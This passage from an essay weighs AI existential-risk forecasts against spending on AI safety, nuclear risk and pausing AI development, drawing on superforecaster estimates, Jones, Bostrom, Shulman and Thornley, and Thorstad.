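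Jones's formula is probably too pessimistic about a small programme in a young field. But while $10 billion would have to remove 2% of the risk to pass the second test, the test does not show that it would. The money would increase the spending that Shulman and Thornley found at least tenfold, so 2% seems achievable, though hardly certain.

None of these sums supports cutting existing safety work. The 0.38% forecast already includes the effects of whatever precautions people take. Hadshar lists reasons tournament teams gave for low estimates: safety research would keep growing, AI systems would help with it, regulation would work, and people would refuse to give AI control of critical systems. A government that stopped paying for precautions because the forecast was low would undermine some of those reasons. The tests estimate the value of spending $10 billion on top of the effort forecasters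 already expected.

### Adding disasters that leave survivors

The superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13%. Subtracting their estimate for extinction leaves 1.75% for disasters with survivors. The tournament had no question about how many people such a disaster would kill on average, so the table includes several possible shares of humanity. The last column gives an upper limit by assuming that every such disaster kills everyone.

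| | Extinction only | Others kill 10% | Others kill 50% | Others kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of death by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.56% | 1.26% | 2.13% |
| Risk per decade, constant rate | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.29% |
| Jones's best budget, published formula | Zero | Zero | Zero | 2.3% of GDP |
| Jones's best budget, all years' costs | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Share of the decade's risk that $10 billion must remove | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
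| The same, on the superforecasters' own dates | 12% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a life in the charity example | $33,000 | $22,500 | $10,000 | $5,900 |

Counting these disasters makes every test easier to pass but changes few of the results. The donor should still give to the charities, even at the upper limit. Jones's best budget is still zero, except at the upper limit with his published formula.

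The second-to-last row doesn't assume a constant rate. The superforecasters expected little extinction risk before 2050. If the total rises evenly between their forecasts for 2030 and 2050, only about 0.009% falls in the next ten years. Counting only extinction, the $10 billion would then have to remove 12% of the decade's risk, which is a lot to expect. But they placed a third of the wider catastrophe risk before 2050, so most of the present-person case for acting this decade comes from disasters with survivors. If those disasters killed half of humanity on average, removing 0.9% of the risk would be enough.

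This row leaves out the possibility that early research also makes AI safer after 2036. Much of that benefit would go to people not yet born.

### Nuclear war or AI?

Someone who accepts these forecasts also has to decide how much to spend on AI compared with other dangers. A forum post titled *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* (XPT is the tournament) applied Shulman and Thornley's method to all the superforecasters' answers. It multiplied each probability by the projected population and the share of people who would die. For catastrophes it used 10%, the minimum share, so those figures are lower bounds. Its author had not checked the calculations, but the figures below follow from the assumptions.

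| Expected deaths | AI, by 2050 | Nuclear, by 2050 | AI, by 2100 | Nuclear, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From catastrophe | 7.1 million | 17.8 million | 22.0 million | 41.4 million |
| From extinction | 2.9 million | 1.0 million | 39.3 million | 7.7 million |

Nuclear weapons come first in the top row at both dates, and AI comes first in the bottom row. This is because superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). Hadshar describes the gap in extinction risk as roughly an order of magnitude, but the medians differ by a factor of three for 2050 and five for 2100.

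The post then valued the deaths at $7 million per American life, with a 3% discount rate. Removing 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, and removing 1% of the nuclear risk would be worth $21 billion. For extinction by 2100, removing 1% of the risk would be worth $10.5 billion for AI and $2 billion for nuclear weapons. The post counts everyone alive in 2100, so most of the benefit in that year would go to people born after the forecasts.

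The two rows overlap because extinction also counts as a catastrophe. To combine them, we can count everyone as dying in the extinction cases and a tenth of humanity in the other catastrophes. This gives 19 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2050 and 10 million from AI. By 2100, the total for AI is slightly higher, at 57 million compared with 48 million for nuclear weapons.

AI's lead is fragile, because nuclear weapons would be ahead by 2100 as well if the catastrophes with survivors killed more than about 14% of humanity on average. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine that kills 5.5 billion people in expectation. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions, and some researchers doubt that the effects on the climate would be so severe. An AI catastrophe might also kill far more than the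 10% minimum. But AI's lead depends on deaths late in the century, when fewer of today's people will be alive. If deaths are weighted by how many of today's people would still be living, the two risks are roughly tied, even if the catastrophes with survivors kill only 10% of humanity. So if the superforecasters are right, someone who counts only people alive today should probably regard nuclear war as the larger danger.

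A longtermist gives most weight to extinction and would normally put AI first, but the superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk makes that ranking less secure. Ord and the superforecasters almost agree about nuclear weapons. He gives a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe over a century, and they give a 0.074% chance of extinction by 2100. But he puts the risk from AI at 10%, far above their estimate, so the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk falls from 100 on his numbers to about 5 on theirs.

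A fivefold lead is small enough that other considerations could overturn it. Shulman and Thornley point out that a nuclear war could leave humanity more vulnerable to a later existential catastrophe, and could harm the character of the societies that shape the future. But extinction figures leave out the chance that AI permanently takes control while people survive, and a longtermist who thinks this likely would put AI further ahead.

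### How the forecasters would divide the money

The forecasters still wanted to give AI a lot of attention. Hadshar reports three questions that participants answered both before and after the tournament. They said how they would divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk, the time of 100 new researchers who could work in many fields, and $50 billion among catastrophic risks in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on them.

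Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, with one exception. On the $50 billion question after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Both groups also gave AI a smaller percentage on that question than on the other two.

Hadshar suggests that the participants saw AI as underfunded at the margin. The first two questions are about adding money and people to existing efforts, while the third is about allocating resources from scratch. Someone could think that reducing nuclear risk deserves more money overall than AI safety and still give the next dollar to AI safety, because others already spend so much on nuclear risk.

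Spending figures support this explanation. The forum post on the XPT forecasts cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. The United States alone spent $5.2 billion on reducing nuclear threats in 2008, about $7.2 billion in 2023 dollars. That is over 140 times the higher AI figure, yet the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe only about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. If each doubling of spending removed the same share of either risk, an extra dollar for AI would have prevented about 75 times as much catastrophe as an extra dollar for nuclear risk. The two spending figures cover different activities, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but even a large error would leave AI ahead. This advantage shrinks as spending on AI safety grows.

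Another possible explanation is that participants followed their own forecasts, since the two questions asked about different kinds of risk. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, where superforecasters thought AI was the greater danger, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, where they thought nuclear weapons were. The published answers can't separate the two explanations, because both the kind of risk and the starting budget differed between the questions.

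Every question required the superforecasters to spend the whole sum on avoiding catastrophes, so their answers also don't show whether they thought AI safety should get money that could otherwise go to fighting malaria or to tax cuts. A person could put AI first on all three questions and still agree that AI safety fails the charity test.

### What people alive today would stop paying for first

Shulman and Thornley compare two government policies. One funds every measure against catastrophe that passes a standard cost-benefit test. The other, which they call a strong longtermist policy, gives overwhelming moral weight to the loss of future generations. They find three potentially significant differences.

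Only the longtermist policy would put significant money into pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-run prospects. The main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. It would save very few people now alive, but they might be enough to prevent a permanent collapse.

Refuges do badly on the present-person view, as an invented example shows. Suppose it costs $1 billion to keep 10,000 Americans in a refuge for ten years, and all of them would survive an event that killed everyone else. If the risk of such an event is 0.05% over the decade, the refuge saves five lives in expectation, at $200 million each. At the 1.05% a decade that Ord's estimate implies, it saves 105 lives at $9.5 million each, still above the $7 million bar. So the present-person view doesn't support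 refuges even when the risk is high. Refuges may also be a weak defence against AI in particular, since survivors could not rebuild much if hostile systems still controlled the world outside.

The longtermist policy would also pay for measures that do protect present people but cost too much to pass the test. Shulman and Thornley's examples include paying researchers large salaries to stop developing technologies that pose even a very small existential risk, and paying other countries for permission to monitor their water for pathogens. To fund these measures, the government would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could sustain such a policy.

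If the risk is lower, many more AI measures fall into this expensive group. To pass for Americans now alive, a $1 billion measure has to remove about 0.01% of the decade's AI risk at Ord's estimate, but about 0.2% at the superforecasters'. The $1 billion project in the charity example removes 0.1%, so it would pass comfortably at the higher risk and fail at the lower one. Projects like this, which cost a lot for the share of risk they remove, would lose present-person support first, and cheap research with a fair chance of helping would lose it last.

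A longtermist government with the same total budget would move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley base this on Ord's estimates, which imply that a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely this century as an existential nuclear catastrophe. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a good way to save lives soon but a less efficient way to protect the long future. If the superforecasters are right, people who count only the living have even more reason to resist the move, because AI is less of a threat to people alive today than Ord believes.

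### Do diminishing returns keep the loss small?

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists would lose little by settling for the cost-benefit policy. The most promising ways to reduce existential risk, including AI safety research, already pass a cost-benefit test, and the measures that fail it are much less effective.

They add that many measures make one another less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and early detection might halve the second. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, the other cuts it by only 0.25. A government that has already funded the best measures therefore gains less from each expensive one that remains.

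This argument depends on the best measures passing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the same two measures must cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points to justify its cost. When the total risk is 1%, both pass. When it is 0.3%, the first removes 0.15 points and passes, but the second removes 0.075 and fails. When it is 0.1%, the first removes only 0.05 points, so the government funds neither, although together they would have removed three quarters of the risk. The expensive measures then no longer look weak by comparison, since there are no funded measures to compare them with.

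The result for AI is less extreme if we assume again that each doubling of the total AI safety budget, starting from $1 billion a decade, removes 1% of the original risk. The table compares the largest budget that passes the US government's test with a budget of 1% of GDP a year, or $3.1 trillion over the decade. As before, the calculation leaves out delay.

| | Ord's risk, 1.05% a decade | Superforecasters' risk, 0.05% a decade |
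|---|---|---|
| Largest budget that passes | $350 billion | $17 billion |
| Share of the risk it removes | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| Further share removed by spending $3.1 trillion | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| The same, in percentage points | 0.033 | 0.004 |

Shulman and Thornley claim that the cost-benefit policy does almost as much as the much larger budget would. The claim holds up fairly well at Ord's estimate of the risk, where the policy achieves almost three quarters as much. It is much weaker at the superforecasters' lower estimate, where the policy achieves about a third as much.

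In percentage points, though, the longtermist loses only about a ninth as much at the lower risk, because there is less risk to remove. The extra $3.1 trillion would save about 300,000 present lives in expectation, at roughly $10 million each. Only a very high value on future generations could justify that spending. If returns follow Jones's formula instead of the doubling rule, a government that counts only present people spends nothing at this level of risk, and the longtermist loses all the risk reduction that spending could have achieved.

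Shulman and Thornley suggest two ways to narrow the gap without asking voters to accept a strong longtermist policy. One is for countries to share the cost. If the members of a coalition together valued the benefit five times as much as the United States does, the largest budget that passes would rise from $17 billion to about $83 billion. Under the doubling rule, the extra spending would remove a further 2.3% of the risk.

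The other is to count what citizens will pay for moral reasons. The US Department of Justice has done this before, when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley calculate that an average of $5 a year from each American would justify $1.65 billion a year for pure longtermist goods, enough to build extensive refuges. If all of it went to AI safety instead, it would roughly double the $17 billion budget and remove another 1% of the risk.

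They want longtermists to accept these limits in politics, out of respect for their fellow citizens and because voters may otherwise fear that longtermists would impose heavy burdens on them. In the doubling example, this means giving up about a quarter of the achievable risk reduction under Ord's estimate of the risk, and about two thirds under the superforecasters'. Private donors who care about future generations can fund some of the remaining reduction.

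## Does a low risk give people alive today a reason to want AI sooner?

People who worry about AI often ask for both more safety research and slower development, but a low estimate of the risk affects the case for each differently. As the risk falls, the amount that people alive today should want spent on safety falls towards zero, but not below it. If advanced AI would cure diseases, slowing it down means that people die who could have been saved, and the number of these deaths doesn't shrink with the risk. Below some level of risk, someone who counts only people alive today should therefore oppose a pause, and even accept a little extra danger to get the technology sooner.

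### Now or never

Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient's illness stands for the ordinary causes of death, which kill about 170,000 people a day.

He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, its medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

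(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If the medicine adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left, the limit falls to 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 67%.

Most people would not value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power 0.74. That lowers the two main limits to about 93% and 26%, still far above the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. But these limits assume that developers must launch now or never, when they could also wait and make the system safer.

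### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model adds that option. Let p be the risk if developers launch today, and let r be the rate at which safety work shrinks it. People die at a yearly rate m before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. Waiting lets safety work remove some of the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. Launching at once is best when

p ≤ (m − m₁) / (m + r).

If the risk is higher than this, developers should wait until it has fallen to that level. With a 50% initial risk and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years, and the risk at launch is still 19%. With a 1% initial risk, developers should launch immediately unless safety work removes more than about 91% of the risk in a year. Even if it removes 99% a year, they should wait less than two months.

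These results assume that 2.5% of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 years left to live but is too high for judging a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average only because it overstates early deaths and understates later ones. The table shows the highest initial risk at which launching immediately is best, first on Bostrom's assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

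| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Bostrom's assumptions | With a 3% discount rate | With a 0.75% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 39% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.04% | 1.03% | 0.29% |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries. This effect matters a lot when the risk is high and safety work is slow, but hardly at all when the risk is low. Discounting can also favour getting AI sooner. If life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, an impatient person wants it to start sooner.

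The lower death rate matters much more when the risk is low. At a 0.38% risk, launching at once is best unless a year of safety work would remove more than 83% of the risk. But the 0.38% figure includes futures in which nobody builds such a system. A decision about launching should use the risk assuming somebody builds one, which is closer to the superforecasters' 1% median assuming AGI by 2070. At 1%, waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work would remove more than about half of the risk.

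Progress that fast is most plausible just before launch, when researchers can test the finished system and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for a few months or years. If, for illustration, the risk halves every month during this pause, then with the 0.75% death rate the best pause is about two months for a starting risk of 0.38% and seven months for a starting risk of 10%. So even a very low risk can justify a short pause. He also models safety tests during the pause and finds that developers do better if they launch when the results are good enough rather than on a date fixed in advance.

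The kind of pause matters too. A company ahead of its rivals can pause to work on safety until they catch up. A worldwide ban could last much longer than anyone intended, or push development into secret military projects.

### What a year's delay costs

If advanced AI would prevent every death from its first day, a one-year delay would let 62 million people die, or 0.75% of humanity. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, which is twice the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Even eliminating that risk would save only 31 million lives in expectation.

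No medicine works that well. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's pause has to remove 0.37 percentage points of risk, and if it would prevent a tenth, 0.07 percentage points. It makes little difference if the treatments take another ten years to develop after launch, because the pause would still delay them by a year and people would still lose a year of their benefits, though later.

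Counting lives treats the death of a 90-year-old as equal to the death of a child. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young, so many people would rather count years of life. Suppose AI medicine gives everyone who is alive to receive it G extra years. A year's delay deprives 0.75% of people of those years, while extinction costs everyone G years plus the 40 they had left. The pause then has to lower the risk by

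0.75 × G / (40 + G) percentage points.

| Extra years for each person | Cut in risk needed | Share of a 0.38% risk | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,360 | 0.73 points | More than all of it | 73% | 7% |
| 20 | 0.25 points | 66% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.15 points | 39% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.04 points | 9% | 4% | 0.4% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can support a year's pause for the sake of people alive today, even if AI would give them 1,400 years of life. If the risk is 0.38%, a pause is hard to justify unless the medical benefits are small or safety work progresses very fast.

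The same calculation can justify taking more risk. In the top row, getting superintelligence a year sooner would be worth raising the risk of extinction from 0.38% to about 1.1%. Some safety research can also save lives by shortening the wait for AI, if developers are going to wait until a system is safe and the research brings that day forward. If AI would prevent all deaths, shortening the wait by one day would save 170,000 lives, twice as many as the $10 billion programme would save by removing 2.1% of the decade's extinction risk.

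### Why a longtermist would wait

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion about delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counted future generations. On that view, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk. Suppose that, barring an existential catastrophe, humanity would last a billion years at a steady size. Each year of delay loses a billionth of that future, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

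In practice, a longtermist can't wait that long, because something else might destroy humanity first. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) accounts for this risk. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly risk from other causes.

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI, which leaves roughly 0.008% a year from other causes. So a longtermist should support a year's pause if it removes more than about 0.008 percentage points of AI risk, or 2% of the superforecasters' estimate for AI. A person who counts only people alive today and expects 1,400-year lives would need the pause to remove 0.73 points, about 90 times as much.

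At low risk, the two views can therefore disagree about whether to delay AI, as well as how much to spend on safety. If the risk is 0.38%, a longtermist would support a year's pause that cut the risk by a tenth. Someone who counts only people alive today would oppose it, even if AI medicine added just ten years to each life.

### Higher incomes without longer lives

Would people alive today still want to hurry if AI made them richer but didn't extend their lives? In *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in an economics journal in 2024, Jones (2023) considers the two benefits separately. In the paper, society either adopts an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it.

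The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. The higher it is, the less a rich person gains from becoming richer. For an AI that brings 10% growth, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% if risk aversion is 2, and up to 1.9% if it is 3. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if the AI with 10% growth also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. This is because longer life directly offsets the risk of death, and its value doesn't fall as people get richer.

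His model includes people born later, so it doesn't test the present-person view alone. But even the lowest of these limits is above the superforecasters' estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets a much stricter limit when higher incomes are the only benefit. With growth of 30% a year, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept a risk of no more than 0.0028%, less than a hundredth of the superforecasters' figure. So at low levels of risk, we can't reliably tell from higher incomes alone whether people alive today should want AI sooner.

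Jones also finds that caring more about the future can make people accept more risk. When he discounts the future very little and assumes that AI brings both infinite wealth and a lower death rate, the highest risk they would accept rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. But this result again assumes that the only choice is between AI now and no AI ever. A longtermist who could wait 20 years for a safer system would give up very little of that future.

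In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's paper to allow for a pause and for ordinary growth while AI is switched off. In one test, AI brings 30% growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, and a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9% a year. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and if either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, but in some other cases it lowers that value by about 0.4%.

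When Houlden let the length of the pause vary, the best pause lasted 5 years in one case and 13 in another. He later found an error in that calculation, and after he corrected it, pauses were worthwhile in more cases. All these tests start from a risk of 1% a year. If the risk were a tenth of that, a pause that removed the same share of it would have roughly a tenth of the safety benefit, but the loss from delaying growth would be much the same.

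### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Bostrom gives everyone who survives the launch the same long life, although new treatments usually reach rich people first. If only a quarter of people got the extra 1,360 years, the average gain would be 340 years, and a year's pause would still have to remove about 0.67 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, hardly less than before. The required reduction barely changes because the people who would get the extra years would also lose them in an extinction. But the other three quarters of humanity would face the risk without getting any extra years.

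People of different ages also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects from AI medicine, so waiting a year barely lowers her life expectancy, and nearly any reduction in risk makes it worthwhile. Someone with a one in twenty chance of dying this year should accept almost five percentage points of extra risk to avoid the same wait. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He rejects the opposing view that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, arguing that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

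The medicine itself is speculative. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends faster development on the ground that only short-term consequences are reasonably predictable. That is a fair objection to forecasts for the next billion years, but a cure for ageing is hardly predictable either, and extinction within ten years would be a short-term consequence. Doubt about the medicine also changes Bostrom's result surprisingly little. Even if AI medicine has only a 1% chance of adding 1,360 years of life, and no benefit otherwise, a year's pause has to remove 0.19 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, which is half of the superforecasters' total. A small chance of an enormous benefit can therefore dominate the calculation even when it counts only people alive today.

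Medicine might also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that people would then lose much less by waiting. He thinks a delay of 50 years might make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, though the case for hurrying depends heavily on it.

The most basic objection is that people want more than long lives for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, and the objection is weaker if the risk is 0.38%. But he also argues that nobody should take such a gamble for the whole world without the consent of a solid majority of its people, which would still be needed if the risk were low.

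Bostrom replies to part of this objection in the paper. Parents may want to wait for their children's sake, but people also want their own parents to live long enough to benefit from AI, and he thinks these two concerns roughly cancel out. He leaves concern for future generations to later work and says that his models don't support any particular policy on their own. He has also told critics that he doesn't claim the present-person view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

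Even a modest concern for future generations would change his result. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. If AI medicine would give them a life expectancy of 1,400 years, each year of waiting reduces it by about 0.73%, so they would accept a delay of more than a decade.

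## How much does the long future add, and what does that rest on?

If the superforecasters are right about extinction, concern for people alive today justifies a modest public budget for AI safety and probably no donations. Any case for spending much more has to rest on the value of people who don't exist yet. The longtermist residual is the part of the case for AI safety spending that depends on counting the existence and welfare of future generations. For a programme that lowers the risk of extinction by d, the residual is d × F, where F is the value of the future that extinction would destroy. Estimates of F run from a few times the value of everyone now alive to numbers with more than forty digits.

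### Adding a few populations to Jones's model

Jones's model includes a term for future generations, but he sets it to zero for his main results. In one variation, he counts as many future people as there are people alive now. He values each of them twice as much as an average living American, because a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. The value at stake therefore triples, and the best budget at a 1% risk rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Across his random runs, the average budget rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33.1% to 15%.

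At the superforecasters' risk of 0.05% a decade, counting one future population is not enough to justify spending. When only people alive today count, Jones's published formula supports spending only if the risk is at least 0.24%, so at 0.05% the stake has to be nearly five times as large. Each future population adds twice the present stake, so about 1.9 of them are needed, or 2.8 on Jones's rougher version of the condition. The best budget therefore rises above zero somewhere between two and three future populations, and with three it is 4.4% of GDP a year.

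Correcting for ten years of costs raises the cut-off to about 2.4%. At the superforecasters' risk, the number of future populations needed rises to about 23, or 190 billion people, which is still tiny compared with the numbers longtermists usually have in mind.

### The astronomical estimates

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They estimate the number of future lives by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many people could live in each century. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, as a typical mammal species might, with 10 billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. The estimate rises to 10²⁷ if humanity fills the Solar System and 10³⁶ if it fills the Milky Way. If conscious digital minds are possible, there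 could be 10⁴⁵ lives in the Milky Way.

Expected value depends on the average over all these possibilities, and the largest ones dominate that average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, however pessimistic someone is about everything else. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They expect many readers to distrust a conclusion driven by such scenarios, so they also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same 10¹⁴ from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

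In expectation, a programme that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million saves about 8,000 present lives. It also saves 100 million future lives on the restricted estimate, or 10¹⁸ on the main estimate.

In their AI example, Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, below the superforecasters' 0.38%. They estimate that $1 billion of well-directed spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes, which lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. Counting only present people, that saves an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times their $4,000 figure for saving a life with bed nets. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the cost falls to $1 per life. But they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on what AI safety work achieves. Their 1% is also ten times the made-up fraction in the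 charity example above.

### How much of the future does one century's safety buy?

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that people should maximise expected value, but he objects to the arithmetic. One of his targets is Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, from which Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe 10¹⁶ as typical of the lower end of such estimates.

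This works only if "existential risk" means the risk over the whole billion years. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. People today might lower the risk in this century, and perhaps in the next few, but they have little control over the other ten million centuries. If someone prevents extinction in 2050, the future they save lasts only until something else causes extinction.

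The other dangers therefore have to enter the sum. If the risk is the same r in every century, the expected number of centuries after this one, given that humanity survives it, is

(1 − r) / r.

If the risk stays at 20% a century, the expected future is only four more centuries. At 1% it is 99 centuries, and at 0.1% it is 999. With 10 billion lives a century, the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives shrinks to 40 billion, about 1 trillion or about 10 trillion, respectively.

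Thorstad shows how much this can matter using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity estimates. In one of their models, a $250 billion programme saves future years of life at $18 to $50 each. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, and the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, each year costs $35,000 to $100,000. If the total risk is instead 1% a century, each year costs $1,800 to $5,000, still far more than the roughly $100 it costs through the best global health programmes.

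### A low risk makes each point worth more

Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's extinction risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that if every century is equally dangerous and equally valuable, the action is worth f centuries of human life, whatever the level of risk. When the risk is higher, the action is more likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is shorter on average, and the two effects cancel exactly.

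If the action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth more when the risk is low. Removing one point is worth five years of humanity's existence if the risk is 20%, and 50 years if it is 2%. Longtermists may therefore weaken their own case when they argue that the world is extremely dangerous, and sceptics may strengthen that case when they argue that the world is safe. This does not happen on the present-person view, because the number of people alive today does not depend on how long humanity will last.

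The table converts the two tournament groups' median forecasts for extinction from all causes by 2100 (1% and 6%) into rates that continue forever. It assumes that there are 10 billion lives a century and that a project removes one thousandth of the risk of extinction from AI.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk per century, all causes | 1.3% | 7.6% |
| Expected centuries after this one | 77 | 12 |
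| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Present lives the project saves | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| Future lives the project saves | 2.9 million | 3.6 million |

Switching from the experts' forecasts to the superforecasters' lower ones reduces the present-person case by seven eighths but the longtermist residual by only a fifth. Low forecasts therefore weaken the argument from future lives much less than the argument from present ones, at least for projects that remove a fixed share of the risk.

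The result depends on the total risk being low, as well as the AI risk. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe but expects engineered pandemics to wipe out humanity within a few centuries should put a low value on AI safety, whether they care only about people alive today or also about the long future.

### Will there be enough people?

Thorstad's remaining correction is to the estimate of 10 billion lives a century. Greaves and MacAskill base their larger figures on how many people a region could support, but people in rich countries have long had far fewer children than they could feed. The world average has fallen from more than five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the level that keeps a population steady.

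He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world average settles at 1.66 births per woman. The number of births each year then shrinks over the following centuries, and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. At 1.8 births per woman, the total is still only about 30 billion.

Groups that have many children might eventually make up most of the population and reverse the decline. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children only partly inherit their parents' views about family size. These are good reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but much weaker reasons to believe that a birth rate of 1.66 will last for a thousand years, because no demographer can foresee how medicine, wealth and custom will change over that time. Thorstad asks readers to allow for that uncertainty, and he notes that digital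 minds, if they are possible, could multiply far more readily than people.

The next table applies these estimates to the charity example at the superforecasters' 0.38% risk. It counts every life equally, whether present or future.

| What follows if humanity survives | Future lives | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Future people not counted | – | $33,000 |
| Births dwindle away | 20–30 billion | $6,900–$9,400 |
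| Steady population, 20% risk a century | 40 billion | $5,500 |
| Steady population, 1.3% risk a century | 770 billion | $340 |
| Steady population, 0.1% risk a century | 10 trillion | $26 |
| Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate | 100 trillion | $2.60 |

The project matches the charities' $5,000 a life once there are about 45 billion future lives to protect, so it fails in the first three rows and passes easily in the rest. A donor can care fully about future generations and still do better with bed nets, if births dwindle away or humanity is likely to destroy itself soon by some other means. (If a future life counts for twice as much as an average present one, as in Jones's model, 30 billion would be enough.)

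But the donor doesn't have to be confident of a long future. Suppose she thinks births will almost certainly dwindle, leaving 25 billion people to come, but gives a 3% chance to the steady population with a 1.3% risk a century. The expected number of future lives is then about 47 billion, and AI safety just passes. This calculation doesn't assume that people settle the galaxy, and 3% isn't an extremely small probability.

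Under the doubling rule, the superforecasters' forecast supported public spending of at most $17 billion over a decade for the sake of living Americans. If the government gave future Americans equal weight, and the ratio of future to living Americans matched the one in the fourth row, the limit would be about $1.6 trillion. It would be about $80 billion if the ratio were instead based on 30 billion future people worldwide.

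### The time of perils

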